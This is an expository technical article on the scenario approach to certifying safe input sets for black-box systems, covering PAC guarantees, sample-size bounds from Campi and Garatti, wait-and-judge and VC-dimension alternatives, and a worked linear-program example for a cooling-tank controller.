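# Certifying Safe Input Sets for Black-Box Systems by the Scenario Approach

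## Black-box systems, safe inputs and statistical guarantees

The scenario approach to safe input sets is a statistical method that uses only test runs to estimate which inputs keep a system within a safety specification. An engineer draws inputs at random, runs the system on each one, and fits a simple model to the results. A theorem about randomly sampled constraints then bounds how often the model is wrong on untested inputs. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined these steps in *Safe inputs approximation for black-box systems* and called the resulting set a PAC ("probably approximately correct") under-approximation of the safe inputs.

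### The system and its safety score

A black-box system is one that a tester can run on chosen inputs and observe without knowing or using its internal workings. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also count a system as a black box when its model is "too complex to explicitly reason about". They give the example of neural networks. Analysts can prove properties of a small network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters generally requires black-box testing, even when all its weights are known.

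As an example, a cooling controller must keep the contents of a tank from rising above 80 °C for an hour. The starting temperature varies from run to run between 20 and 70 °C, and the heat that the process adds varies between 0 and 10 kilowatts. Each pair of these values is an input x, and the rectangle of all such pairs is the input region. The tester sees only the thermometer log, whether the controller is ten lines of code or a large neural network.

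The tester draws inputs from a probability distribution over the region. This distribution is commonly uniform, in which case the probability of any part of the rectangle is its share of the area. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, defend this choice for black boxes because it gives every state equal importance and turns probability into volume. Their theorems also hold for any other distribution, as long as the samples come from it. They use a fixed distribution to measure the size of sets, not to predict where the system will spend its time. If the tank nearly always starts hot, for example, the system could spend most of a working day in a corner that fills 1 percent of the rectangle.

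A safety specification rules out some bad event, here a reading above 80 °C. To fit a model, the tester needs a number for each run instead of just a pass or fail. That number is the safety score s(x), which is at most zero when the run on x meets the specification and positive when the run violates it. For the tank, s(x) can be the highest reading of the hour minus 80. A run that peaks at 74 °C scores −6, and one that peaks at 83.5 °C scores 3.5. Scoring every pass −1 and every failure 1 would identify the same safe inputs, but it would not record how near each run came to the limit. It would also be harder to model, because a smooth model fits gradual changes much better than sudden jumps.

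More elaborate specifications work the same way. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. If d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, the smaller of 500 − d_h and 100 − d_v is positive exactly when both separations are too short, so its largest value over the flight is a valid safety score. Engineers who write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, can compute a similar number called robustness, which has the opposite sign and is high for safe runs. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate robustness. In the aircraft example, a shortfall of 50 feet is a tenth of the horizontal limit and half of the vertical one, but the score counts both as 50 feet.

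### Which way to err

The safe input set contains every x in the region with s(x) ≤ 0. Mathematicians call such a set a preimage, meaning all the inputs that a function maps into a chosen set of outputs. Its exact shape is usually out of reach, even for people who can look inside the system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, explain the difficulty for neural networks: an exact computation has to split the input region into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. What one can hope for is a set A that errs in a known direction:

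- A is an under-approximation if x ∈ A implies s(x) ≤ 0.
- A is an over-approximation if s(x) ≤ 0 implies x ∈ A.

Suppose the tank's heat load is fixed at 5 kilowatts and its safe starting temperatures run from 20 to 62 °C, though no one knows this. The interval from 20 to 58 °C is an under-approximation. An operator who starts the tank only within it never overheats the contents, but gives up four degrees of usable range. The interval from 20 to 66 °C is an over-approximation, and an operator who relied on it would overheat the tank on every start between 62 and 66 °C. An under-approximation is therefore the better choice for deciding which starts to permit. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* that under-approximations give the stronger guarantee of compliance.

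Over-approximations are useful for ruling inputs out. Any starting temperature above 66 °C is certainly unsafe, so an alarm that trips only above that never gives a false warning. Björklund and colleagues use both kinds of approximation to certify outliers, which are inputs unlike those a network was built for. The choice of approximation flips when the set of interest is the unsafe one, because the complement of an over-approximation of the unsafe inputs is an under-approximation of the safe ones.

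Either implication is trivial to satisfy if size does not matter. The empty set under-approximates every safe input set, and the whole region over-approximates it. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximize the volume of the under-approximation and minimize the volume of the over-approximation. Their implications hold for every input because their algorithm works from the network's weights. A tester who has only a finite list of runs needs a weaker guarantee.

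### Two separate probabilities

The weaker notion allows the set to contain a few unsafe inputs and quantifies how many. It uses two probabilities, which readers new to the subject often confuse.

An error level of ε = 0.01 means that a fresh input drawn at random from the region has at most a 1 percent chance of being unsafe yet included in the set. The confidence 1 − β is needed because the tester's N inputs are also random. They might all fall in the cool corner of the rectangle, and the fitted model would then reflect nothing of the hot side, so the bound on fresh inputs cannot hold for every possible sample. With β = 0.001, if a thousand testers each drew their own N inputs and followed the same procedure, on average at most one would get a set that breaks the 1 percent bound, and that tester could not tell from the sample that it had happened.

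Written out, a set A computed from N independent samples is a PAC under-approximation if

P^N [ P( x ∈ A and s(x) > 0 ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability P is taken over one fresh input, and the outer probability P^N is taken over the whole sample. "Approximately correct" refers to the inner bound, and "probably" refers to the outer bound.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* that the required sample size depends on β only through a logarithm, so a tester can set β to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰ without needing many more samples. At that level, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail hardly matters in practice. Making the error level ε ten times smaller, however, takes about ten times as many runs.

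This way of stating a guarantee goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant asked which logical rules a machine can learn from random examples in a feasible number of steps. A class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produces a rule that accepts no negative examples and rejects at most a share 1/h of the positive ones. The parameter h sets both the confidence level and the error bound, though Valiant notes that two separate parameters would be more precise.

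Valiant illustrates the sampling argument with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. In a sample of 2h(S + ln h) marbles, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that the types missing from the sample make up at most 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, this is about 2,900 marbles, however many the urn holds. The theorem behind the scenario approach gives a sufficient sample size of the same form, with the number of decision variables m in place of S.

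Valiant's learned rules, though, never give a wrong yes and rarely give a wrong no, whereas a PAC under-approximation may give a wrong yes on a share ε of the region, and its definition does not limit wrong noes. This is less reassuring for safety, and it results from knowing nothing about the system's internals.

### Three answers to "is it safe?"

One possible answer is formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system to prove that every input in the region is safe. Corso and colleagues write that because the model is known, the method can find any failures that exist or prove that there are none, but it often has trouble with large systems.

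The more basic obstacle with a black box is that passing tests don't rule out failures at untested inputs. Suppose the tank passes at starting temperatures of 50.0 and 50.1 °C. A software fault could still make it fail at 50.05 °C. A known limit on how fast the score can change with the input, called a Lipschitz constant, could rule out such a failure, but testers of black boxes rarely have one. Wu and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge of that sort, full guarantees over finite or infinite time are generally infeasible for black-box systems with random disturbances.

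A proof also gives a yes-or-no answer, and for many systems the answer is no. Zhang and colleagues use a small network that assigns each point on a square to one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. A single misassigned point near a border refutes the claim that the network gets the whole first quadrant right, but it doesn't show whether the network fails on a sliver of the quadrant or on half of it.

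The second answer is a pass rate from random tests. The tester draws N inputs, runs the system on each and counts failures. If there are none, a short calculation bounds the unsafe share of the region. Were that share larger than ε, each run would pass with probability below 1 − ε, and all N would pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting this last quantity equal to β gives

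ε = ln(1/β) / N.

A thousand clean runs at β = 0.001 bound the unsafe share at about 0.7 percent. To bound it at 1 percent (ε = 0.01), a tester needs 691 clean runs at β = 0.001 and about 4,600 at β = 10⁻²⁰. The test needs no model and works for a system of any size. Statistical model checking develops the same idea into a family of hypothesis tests on sampled runs. Xue and colleagues (2020) describe it as a compromise between verification and testing.

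Random testing gives only one failure rate for the whole region. If 18 percent of the starting points in the rectangle overheat the tank, the estimated rate will be near 18 percent, but the operator still won't know which starting points to avoid.

One can propose a smaller set, such as all starts below 45 °C, and run the pass-rate test on fresh samples from that set alone. This is valid, and worth considering for anyone who already has a good guess at the safe inputs. But someone has to supply the guess, and under this simple formula, runs that helped shape the guess cannot also be used to test it.

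The third answer is a certified set, which describes where in the region the system is safe, with a bound on how much of that description is wrong. For the tank, the set's boundary might be a curve across the rectangle, with the allowed starting temperature falling as the heat load rises. The operator can check a planned start against the set before switching anything on. The scenario approach produces such a set from one batch of runs, and its theorem allows the same runs to both shape and certify the set.

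Other methods can also identify safe inputs with a statistical guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) covers the safe part of a network's input region with boxes and bounds the share of unsafe points in each box at a chosen confidence level. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues on testing safety-critical systems, covers sampling-based failure analysis first and then formal methods. A certified set combines features of both, since the evidence comes from samples and the result is a region, as in a formal analysis.

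### What the 2019 paper proposed

Xue and colleagues presented their method in November 2019 at a conference on engineering complex computer systems in Guangzhou. The method uses independent random samples of the input region, and the system's outputs on them, to compute what they call a PAC model of the system with respect to the safety specification. This model is in effect a simple formula w(x) that approximates the safety score to within a margin ξ. The certified set consists of the inputs for which w(x) stays on the safe side of zero even after the margin is added.

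The fitting problem is a linear program, which means choosing values for a list of unknowns to minimize a weighted sum of them while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Standard software solves such problems reliably, even with many thousands of inequalities.

Xue and colleagues claim that the size of this program does not depend on the dimension of the system's state space, that is, on how many internal variables the system has. They also claim that the program does not depend on the system's internal mechanism, so the method applies to systems that existing techniques could not handle. Both claims follow because each run contributes only its input x and its score s(x) to the program. The inequalities therefore have the same form however many variables the controller behind the score tracks, and whether it consists of differential equations or compiled code.

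Someone still has to run the system N times, and a bigger system usually takes longer to run. The number of inputs, unlike the number of internal variables, affects the program, because a formula in many inputs tends to need many coefficients.

The 2019 method uses a system's final output for each input. In 2020 Xue and colleagues extended the approach to systems observed over a period of time. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses linear programs to find sets of states where, for most states in the set, some control action keeps the system inside the set for one more step. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) applies the scenario approach to safety over several steps under random disturbances, partly because it needs fewer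 samples than an older type of statistical argument.

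## How a finite sample bounds violations on unseen inputs

The guarantees of all these methods come from one theorem about optimization problems with too many constraints to enforce. Fitting a model to the tank's safety score is such a problem because the model should stay within its margin of the score at each of the rectangle's infinitely many points.

### From infinitely many constraints to N

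In general form, the problem is to choose m unknowns z = (z₁, …, z_m) that

minimize c·z subject to g(z, δ) ≤ 0 for every case δ.

A case δ is one possible situation, such as one starting point of the tank. The vector c holds fixed weights. The function g is convex in z, so if two choices of z satisfy the constraint for a given case, every choice on the straight line between them does too.

Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, point out that efficient exact methods exist only when g depends on δ in certain simple ways, for example as a polynomial. A black box supplies no formula for g. A grid over the cases needs none, but its number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of δ. Calafiore and Campi instead draw N independent cases δ₁, …, δ_N from a probability distribution P and keep only their N constraints. This gives an ordinary convex program that standard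 software can solve.

Dropping constraints can only lower the optimal cost, so the sampled program's solution z_N looks at least as good as the true one. The price is that some unseen cases may break it. The violation probability measures how many:

V(z) = P( g(z, δ) > 0 ).

V(z_N) is random because z_N depends on the random sample. The aim is to show that V(z_N) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample.

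V measures how often a solution fails, not by how much. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example with a single unknown z to minimize. One case in a million requires z to be at least 1,000,000, and all the others require only z ≥ 0. Unless the sample includes one of the rare cases, the sampled program returns z = 0. That solution has a violation probability of one in a million, but when it fails, it falls short by 1,000,000.

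*Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) introduces its software for scenario programs with a much simpler example, finding the shortest interval that contains N random numbers. The unknowns are the interval's center and half-width, so m = 2. Each number adds the constraint that it lies inside the interval, and V is the probability that the next number falls outside.

### Support constraints

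The lowest and highest of the N numbers determine the interval, so removing any other number leaves it unchanged. Removing either of those two shrinks it. A sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, so the interval has two.

Calafiore and Campi prove that a convex program in m unknowns has at most m support constraints, however many samples it contains. They suppose, for contradiction, that there are m + 1. Removing the k-th would then allow a solution z_k with a lower objective value, which satisfies every constraint except possibly the k-th. They then draw a line segment from the original optimum to each z_k and intersect all m + 1 segments with a hyperplane on which the objective is constant and slightly below its optimal value. This gives m + 1 points, each of which satisfies every constraint except possibly its own.

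These points lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any m + 1 points in such a space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. (Calafiore and Campi find a similar point by a longer elimination argument.) For each constraint, the one point that might violate it belongs to one group, so every point in the other group satisfies it, and by convexity so does the shared point. The shared point therefore satisfies all the constraints with an objective value below the optimum, which is impossible.

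### The average violation

The limit on support constraints gives a bound on V through a leave-one-out argument. We draw N + 1 cases instead of N. For each case in turn, we set it aside, solve the program with the other N, and check whether the solution violates the case set aside.

If the solution violates the case set aside, then putting that case back must change the solution. The case is therefore a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 cases, and there are at most m of those. So at most m of the N + 1 checks can fail, whatever the sample. Each case set aside is also a fresh random case for a solution built from N others, so the chance that its check fails is the average of V(z_N). Hence

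E[ V(z_N) ] ≤ m / (N + 1).

For the interval with N = 99, the bound is 2/100, which is exact if the numbers come from a continuous distribution. The 99 numbers divide the line into 100 gaps, each gap holds 1 percent of the probability on average, and the interval leaves out the two end gaps.

### The high-confidence theorem

An average of 2 percent still allows an occasional sample with a much larger violation. Calafiore and Campi first bounded the probability of such samples with Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. This gives the sample size N ≥ m/(εβ) − 1. For m = 2 unknowns and ε = β = 0.01, they needed 19,999 constraints, which a PC handled easily. But N grows in proportion to 1/β, and is about 400 million for m = 4, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

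Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, gave a far better bound, C(N, m)(1 − ε)^(N−m), where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N. It brings the 400 million down to about 4,400. Two years later Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the version now in general use:

P^N[ V(z_N) > ε ] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

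The right-hand side is a binomial tail, the probability of getting fewer than m heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A tester picks ε and β, then takes the smallest N for which this probability is at most β.

The interval example explains the comparison with coin tosses. The interval's violation probability is the total probability in the two end gaps. The gaps are interchangeable, so this total has the same distribution as the total of the two topmost gaps. Those two gaps together hold more than ε exactly when fewer than two of the N numbers land in the top slice of probability ε. This is like getting fewer than two heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

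Campi and Garatti's proof covers every problem that has exactly m support constraints with probability 1, which they call fully supported. Take M random cases, with M ≥ m. There are C(M, m) possible choices of which m cases are the support constraints, all equally likely, and exactly one of them occurs. A given choice occurs when the solution built from those m cases alone satisfies the other M − m. If that solution has violation probability α, this happens with probability (1 − α)^(M−m). Writing F for the distribution of α over random draws of m cases, the probabilities of all the choices must add up to 1:

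C(M, m) ∫ (1 − α)^(M−m) dF(α) = 1 for every M ≥ m.

The only distribution that satisfies all of these equations is F(α) = α^m. The violation of a solution built from m cases therefore has the same distribution in every fully supported problem, regardless of the constraints and P. Setting M = N and integrating only over α > ε shows that the probability of a violation greater than ε equals the binomial tail.

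Other problems have fewer than m support constraints in some samples. For these, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball centered on it and inflate the ball until it touches enough constraints to bring the total to m. The ball violates every constraint that its center violates, so the tail is an upper bound for these problems. No smaller bound that depends only on N, m and ε can hold for all convex programs, because fully supported ones attain this bound.

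Their example resembles the safety problem. They draw 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown distribution and find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The unknowns are the slope and height of the strip's middle line and its half-width, so m = 3. The theorem gives confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip contains at least 99 percent of the distribution. For the same strip, the 2006 formula gives an upper bound of 48.4 on the failure probability, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. If the vertical axis shows safety scores, the middle line is the fitted model and the half-width is the margin ξ.

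### How many samples

For the tank, a model of the form a + b·(starting temperature) + c·(heat load) has m = 4 unknowns, including its margin. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial tail first drops to β at N = 2,126.

A simpler condition avoids the search for N. Wu and colleagues use it in the form

N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + m ).

The simple rule follows from Chernoff's inequality for coin tosses. When the expected number of heads, Nε, is at least m − 1, the chance of fewer than m heads is at most exp(−(Nε − m + 1)² / (2Nε)). This is below β whenever Nε ≥ 2 ln(1/β) + 2(m − 1), and the simple rule requires a slightly larger Nε. For the tank it gives 200 × (13.82 + 4), or 3,564 samples after rounding up, about two-thirds more than necessary.

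| m | ε | β | Smallest N from the binomial tail | N from the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 2,126 | 3,564 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹² | 3,657 | 6,327 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 21,342 | 35,632 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 3,260 | 4,764 |

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than improving the accuracy. Cutting the chance of an unlucky sample from one in a million to one in a trillion takes 72 percent more runs, but cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as many. If each run of the tank takes an hour of real time, the 2,126 runs for ε = 0.01 take about three months, and the 21,342 runs for ε = 0.001 take almost two and a half years.

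For m = 1 the tail reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as for a series of clean test runs. With ε = 0.01, bringing it down to β = 10⁻⁶ takes 1,375 runs. The tank's four unknowns require about 750 more runs than a single unknown, but the same data can be used both to fit the model and to certify it.

### What the theorem requires

The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and V refers to that same distribution. The leave-one-out argument relies on this because it treats the case set aside as interchangeable with a future one. But the distribution can be unknown; Calafiore and Campi stress that their bound holds for any distribution P, so it also applies to cases that were merely observed.

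The constraint has to be convex in the unknowns z for each fixed case, but it can depend on the case in any way. This makes the theorem usable for black boxes, because a model whose coefficients enter linearly gives convex constraints even if the score jumps or oscillates as the input changes. Such a score makes the fitted margin wide, but the bound on V remains valid.

Campi and Garatti also assume that the sampled program is feasible, meaning that some z satisfies all its constraints, and that its feasible region has a nonempty interior. The optimum must exist and be unique. Linear programs often have several optimal solutions, so a fixed rule must select one, such as the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. If some samples yield no optimum, the binomial tail is still an upper bound, but only on the probability that a solution exists and violates more than ε of the cases.

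The theorem covers only the optimal solution of the sampled program. Another z that satisfies all N constraints may do far worse on unseen cases. Adjusting the coefficients by hand after solving therefore voids the guarantee, even if the adjusted model still fits every sample.

### Discarding samples at a known price

A few outlying runs can make the fit too conservative. If three runs out of two thousand score far above their neighbors, the margin must grow to cover them, and that larger margin applies to every input. Campi and Garatti (2007) proposed letting the user see the sampled constraints and then discard those that hurt the objective most.

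This looks like cheating, and without a correction it would be. Xue, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, state the corrected condition for k discarded samples:

C(k+m−1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+m−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The sum now runs up to k + m − 1 because the discarded samples count as failures, and the factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which ones to discard. Any selection procedure is allowed, including a greedy one, provided that the final solution violates all k discarded constraints with probability 1. For the tank, discarding ten runs at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶ raises the required sample from 2,126 to about 4,720. The larger sample is worthwhile if the ten runs would otherwise have made the margin useless. Later work, including *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded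 constraints* (2020), looks for conditions under which the tightest guarantees still hold after samples are discarded.

Another way to limit the effect of outliers is to allow constraint violations with a penalty. Wooding and colleagues give each sample its own slack, an amount by which the solution may exceed the constraint, and add the total slack to the objective with a weight ρ. The number of samples whose constraints are violated is known only after solving, so this version needs a bound that the tester can evaluate then.

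### Waiting and then judging

The binomial tail covers the worst case, in which sampled constraints determine all m unknowns, but often they determine fewer. In the safety program, fixed limits on the coefficients may determine many of the unknowns, and these limits do not count as support constraints because they are not random. In 2018 Campi and Garatti published a "wait-and-judge" theorem, which gives the error level as a function of k, the number of support constraints the tester observes after solving the program.

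*Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) uses that theorem and assumes non-degeneracy, meaning that with probability 1 the support constraints alone give the same solution as the full set of constraints. Duplicate samples break this assumption. If the highest number in the interval example occurs twice, removing either copy leaves the interval unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but the interval still depends on having at least one of them.

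The current version, as Wooding and colleagues give it, drops the assumption. It replaces the support constraints by a support list, a set of samples that reproduces the solution and from which no sample can be dropped. The size of the smallest such list is the complexity k. The bound is then ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) Σ_{i=k}^{N−1} C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k).

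A few lines of code can solve this by repeatedly halving an interval. For the tank's 2,126 runs at β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.93 percent if k = 1, 1.05 percent if k = 2, 1.16 percent if k = 3 and 1.27 percent if k = 4. The new bound is only slightly below the planned 1 percent in the best case and slightly above it in the worst, because it has to hold for every possible value of k at once.

The gain is much larger for models with many unknowns. With m = 100 and N = 20,000, the binomial tail bounds the violation probability at about 0.77 percent for β = 10⁻⁶. If the solution turns out to depend on only ten samples, the wait-and-judge bound from the same runs is about 0.2 percent.

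Under non-degeneracy, Wooding and colleagues also give a lower bound on V, so the tester learns roughly how large the violation is. Their toolbox computes both bounds for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs. It finds the complexity by keeping the samples that appear to affect the optimum, solving again with only those, and then removing any that are unnecessary. It warns the user when it detects degeneracy, in which case only the upper bound is reliable. If the search stops at a support list larger than the smallest one, the resulting bound is looser but still valid.

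With judging afterwards, the tester does not know in advance how many samples to draw. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) handles this with a loop in which the tester guesses k, draws enough samples for that k, solves the problem, and counts the actual support. If the count exceeds the guess, the tester raises the guess and draws a fresh sample. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, adapt an incremental scheme that keeps the earlier samples and adds to them. It uses somewhat larger sample sizes at each stage to keep the final guarantee valid despite repeated looks at the data. This is attractive for slow systems because, with luck, the tester can stop early.

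### Programs that are not convex

If the model is a neural network whose weights are the unknowns, the constraints are not convex and the limit of m support constraints no longer holds. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) argues that the standard proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. If so, the binomial tail would hold for any non-degenerate problem with another limit h on that number, with h replacing m.

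Gallo and colleagues note that the binomial tail does not hold in general for non-convex problems, even when their complexity has a known limit. Campi and Garatti's proof also uses convexity to handle problems with fewer than m support constraints.

The wait-and-judge bound carries over to non-convex programs. According to Gallo and colleagues, the formula for ε(k) above applies unchanged as long as the optimum exists and is unique. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) showed how to assess a non-convex solution after finding it, using the size of a sub-sample that yields the same solution. Their theory also covers decisions made by rules other than minimizing an objective function.

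The result is hard to apply in practice for three reasons. It concerns the true optimum, which may be too hard to find. A sample can belong to the support list even if its constraint isn't tight at the solution, so finding the list may require removing samples one at a time and re-solving a hard problem each time. Finally, the complexity can be as large as N, in which case the bound is 1 and provides no guarantee.

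Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties for constraints of the form g(z) ≤ b(δ), where the unknowns z and the random case δ are on opposite sides. With q such inequalities, only the smallest observed value of b matters in each, so at most q samples determine all the constraints. The binomial tail bound then holds with q in place of m, even for solutions that are not optimal. They tested this on scheduling four power generators to meet hourly demand over a day, with 480 unknowns, 384 of them binary, and weekday demand data from mainland Spain for 2014 to 2024.

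Computing the general non-convex bound took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. The bound that uses the special structure took half a millisecond and was slightly looser in some of the twelve test periods. Every bound was above the violation rate measured on held-out days. The faster bound doesn't help with fitting a safety model, because the model's coefficients multiply functions of the sampled input and cannot be separated from them.

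Wooding and colleagues also point to a newer theory based on compression, in which a procedure reduces the data to a subset that carries the relevant information. The theory bounds the probability that a new observation would change the subset. It assumes very little about how the procedure works, so it may apply to modern learning methods that never reach an exact optimum.

### The older route through VC dimension

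Statistical learning theory offers a different way to handle non-convex models. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Here each rule corresponds to one choice of the unknowns, and it labels a case according to whether that choice violates the constraint. A family with a small VC dimension cannot fit arbitrary patterns, so a rule that fits many random samples is likely to fit new ones. Wu and colleagues use the sufficient sample size

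N ≥ (5/ε)( ln(4/β) + vc · ln(40/ε) ),

where vc is the VC dimension.

With vc = 4, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the VC bound requires 24,190 samples, nearly seven times as many as the simple scenario rule and more than eleven times as many as the binomial tail. The gap widens as ε falls, because ε also appears inside the logarithm that multiplies vc. At ε = 0.001, the VC bound requires 287,942 samples and the binomial tail requires 21,342.

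Part of the difference is that the VC bound holds simultaneously for every model in the family that satisfies all the sampled constraints, while the scenario theorem covers only the optimal one. This is an advantage for neural networks, since training rarely finds the best weights, and the VC bound applies to any weights that fit the samples. A tester can also adjust such a model by hand, as long as it still fits every sample.

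Calafiore and Campi moved away from VC theory for two reasons. Bounding the VC dimension of a family of constraints is often difficult and can lead to overcautious estimates, whereas the scenario theorem uses the number of unknowns, which is trivial to count. Some convex programs also have constraint families of infinite VC dimension, for which the VC bound gives no sample size but the scenario theorem still works. Wu and colleagues use VC dimension for functions that are nonlinear in their coefficients, such as neural networks. When they want to use fewer samples, they switch to functions that are linear in their coefficients and apply the scenario theorem.

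## Building the linear program and reading off the safe set

To apply the theorem to safety, we need a model with convex constraints and a rule for deciding which inputs are safe according to the fitted model. Xue and colleagues (2019) used a linear program for the fit, and Xue and colleagues (2020) wrote one out for a system's output over time. Replacing the output with the safety score gives the program below.

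In a one-dimensional example small enough to solve by hand, the input x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and the score is s(x) = x⁴ − 0.25. The tester can see the score of each run but does not know the formula. The safe inputs are those with |x| ≤ 0.707, about 71 percent of the interval.

### From runs to a certified set

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a template w(c, x), a formula whose unknown coefficients c = (c₁, …, c_k) enter linearly. The example uses c₁ + c₂x + c₃x².
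2. Count the unknowns m, choose ε and β, and find the number of runs N. The quadratic template has three coefficients and a margin, so m = 4, and 2,126 runs are enough for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.
3. Draw N inputs independently from the distribution over the region.
4. Run the system on each input x_i and compute its score s(x_i).
5. Solve the linear program for the best coefficients c* and margin ξ*.
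6. Declare an input x safe if w(c*, x) + ξ* ≤ 0.

The tester chooses the template before collecting the data because N depends on the template's size and the theorem assumes that the form of the constraints is fixed in advance. A tester who changes the template after a disappointing result needs new runs or a correction for the second attempt.

The template has to be linear only in its coefficients. Xue and colleagues (2020) give the example c₁e^(x₁x₂)t + c₂ ln(x₂t²), where t is time. Once x₁, x₂ and t are known from a run, e^(x₁x₂)t and ln(x₂t²) are numbers that multiply the unknowns c₁ and c₂. A template such as e^(c₁x) does not qualify because c₁ is in the exponent.

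### The two-sided program

The program looks for the model with the smallest worst error on the samples:

minimize ξ over c and ξ, subject to

w(c, x_i) − s(x_i) ≤ ξ and s(x_i) − w(c, x_i) ≤ ξ for i = 1, …, N,

−U_c ≤ c_l ≤ U_c for each coefficient, and 0 ≤ ξ ≤ U_ξ.

The two inequalities for each run together mean |w(c, x_i) − s(x_i)| ≤ ξ. In the example, a run at x = 0.6 has the score 0.1296 − 0.25 = −0.1204, so it contributes c₁ + 0.6c₂ + 0.36c₃ + 0.1204 ≤ ξ and −(c₁ + 0.6c₂ + 0.36c₃ + 0.1204) ≤ ξ. Both come from one random case, so N is the number of runs, not inequalities.

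The limits U_c and U_ξ bound the unknowns, so an optimum exists whenever the program is feasible. Xue and colleagues (2020) set both to 100 in their examples. The program is always feasible if U_ξ is at least the largest absolute score, because setting every coefficient to zero and ξ to that value satisfies all the constraints. Limits on the coefficients can also encode known facts. For example, in their work on one-step safety, Wu and colleagues use a template that is non-negative throughout the safe states whenever its coefficients lie between 0 and an upper limit.

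The linear program predates its use for safety. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces it to interval regression, in which Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1990) used linear programming to find the narrowest intervals that contain all the observed outputs. Campi and colleagues (2009) added scenario guarantees and called the results interval predictor models. A tester can now solve such a program with ordinary software. The toolbox of Wooding and colleagues accepts constraints as tables of numbers, one entry per sample, so the tester needs no formula for the black box. The toolbox can also add a strictly convex penalty on distance from a reference solution, which makes the optimum unique.

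The example is easiest to solve with u = x² on the horizontal axis. The score becomes u² − 0.25, a curve that bends upward between u = 0 and u = 1. By symmetry the best quadratic has no x term, so it is a straight line in u. The chord that joins the ends of the curve is u − 0.25. The parallel line that touches the curve from below, at u = 0.5, is u − 0.5. The line with the smallest worst error runs halfway between them. With many samples, the fit therefore tends to

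w(x) = x² − 0.375 and ξ = 0.125.

A finite sample gives a margin no larger than this, because it enforces fewer constraints. An input is certified when x² − 0.375 + 0.125 ≤ 0, which means |x| ≤ 0.5. The certified inputs make up half the region and 71 percent of the safe inputs.

### Why the upper side is enough

Suppose the certified set contains an unsafe input x. Then w(c*, x) + ξ* ≤ 0 < s(x), so the score exceeds the model by more than ξ*, which violates the constraint s(x) − w(c*, x) ≤ ξ*. Every wrongly certified input therefore violates the program's constraints, and the theorem bounds the probability of such inputs by ε. The argument does not use the other inequality, which stops the model from lying far above the score.

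A tester who only wants safe inputs can therefore drop it and solve a one-sided program:

minimize the average of w(c, x) over the region, subject to

w(c, x_i) ≥ s(x_i) for i = 1, …, N, and −U_c ≤ c_l ≤ U_c for each coefficient.

The certified set is then {x : w(c*, x) ≤ 0}. A template with a constant term needs no separate margin, because the constant can raise the whole model above the scores. Without the margin, the example has three unknowns instead of four, so the required number of runs falls from 2,126 to 1,905.

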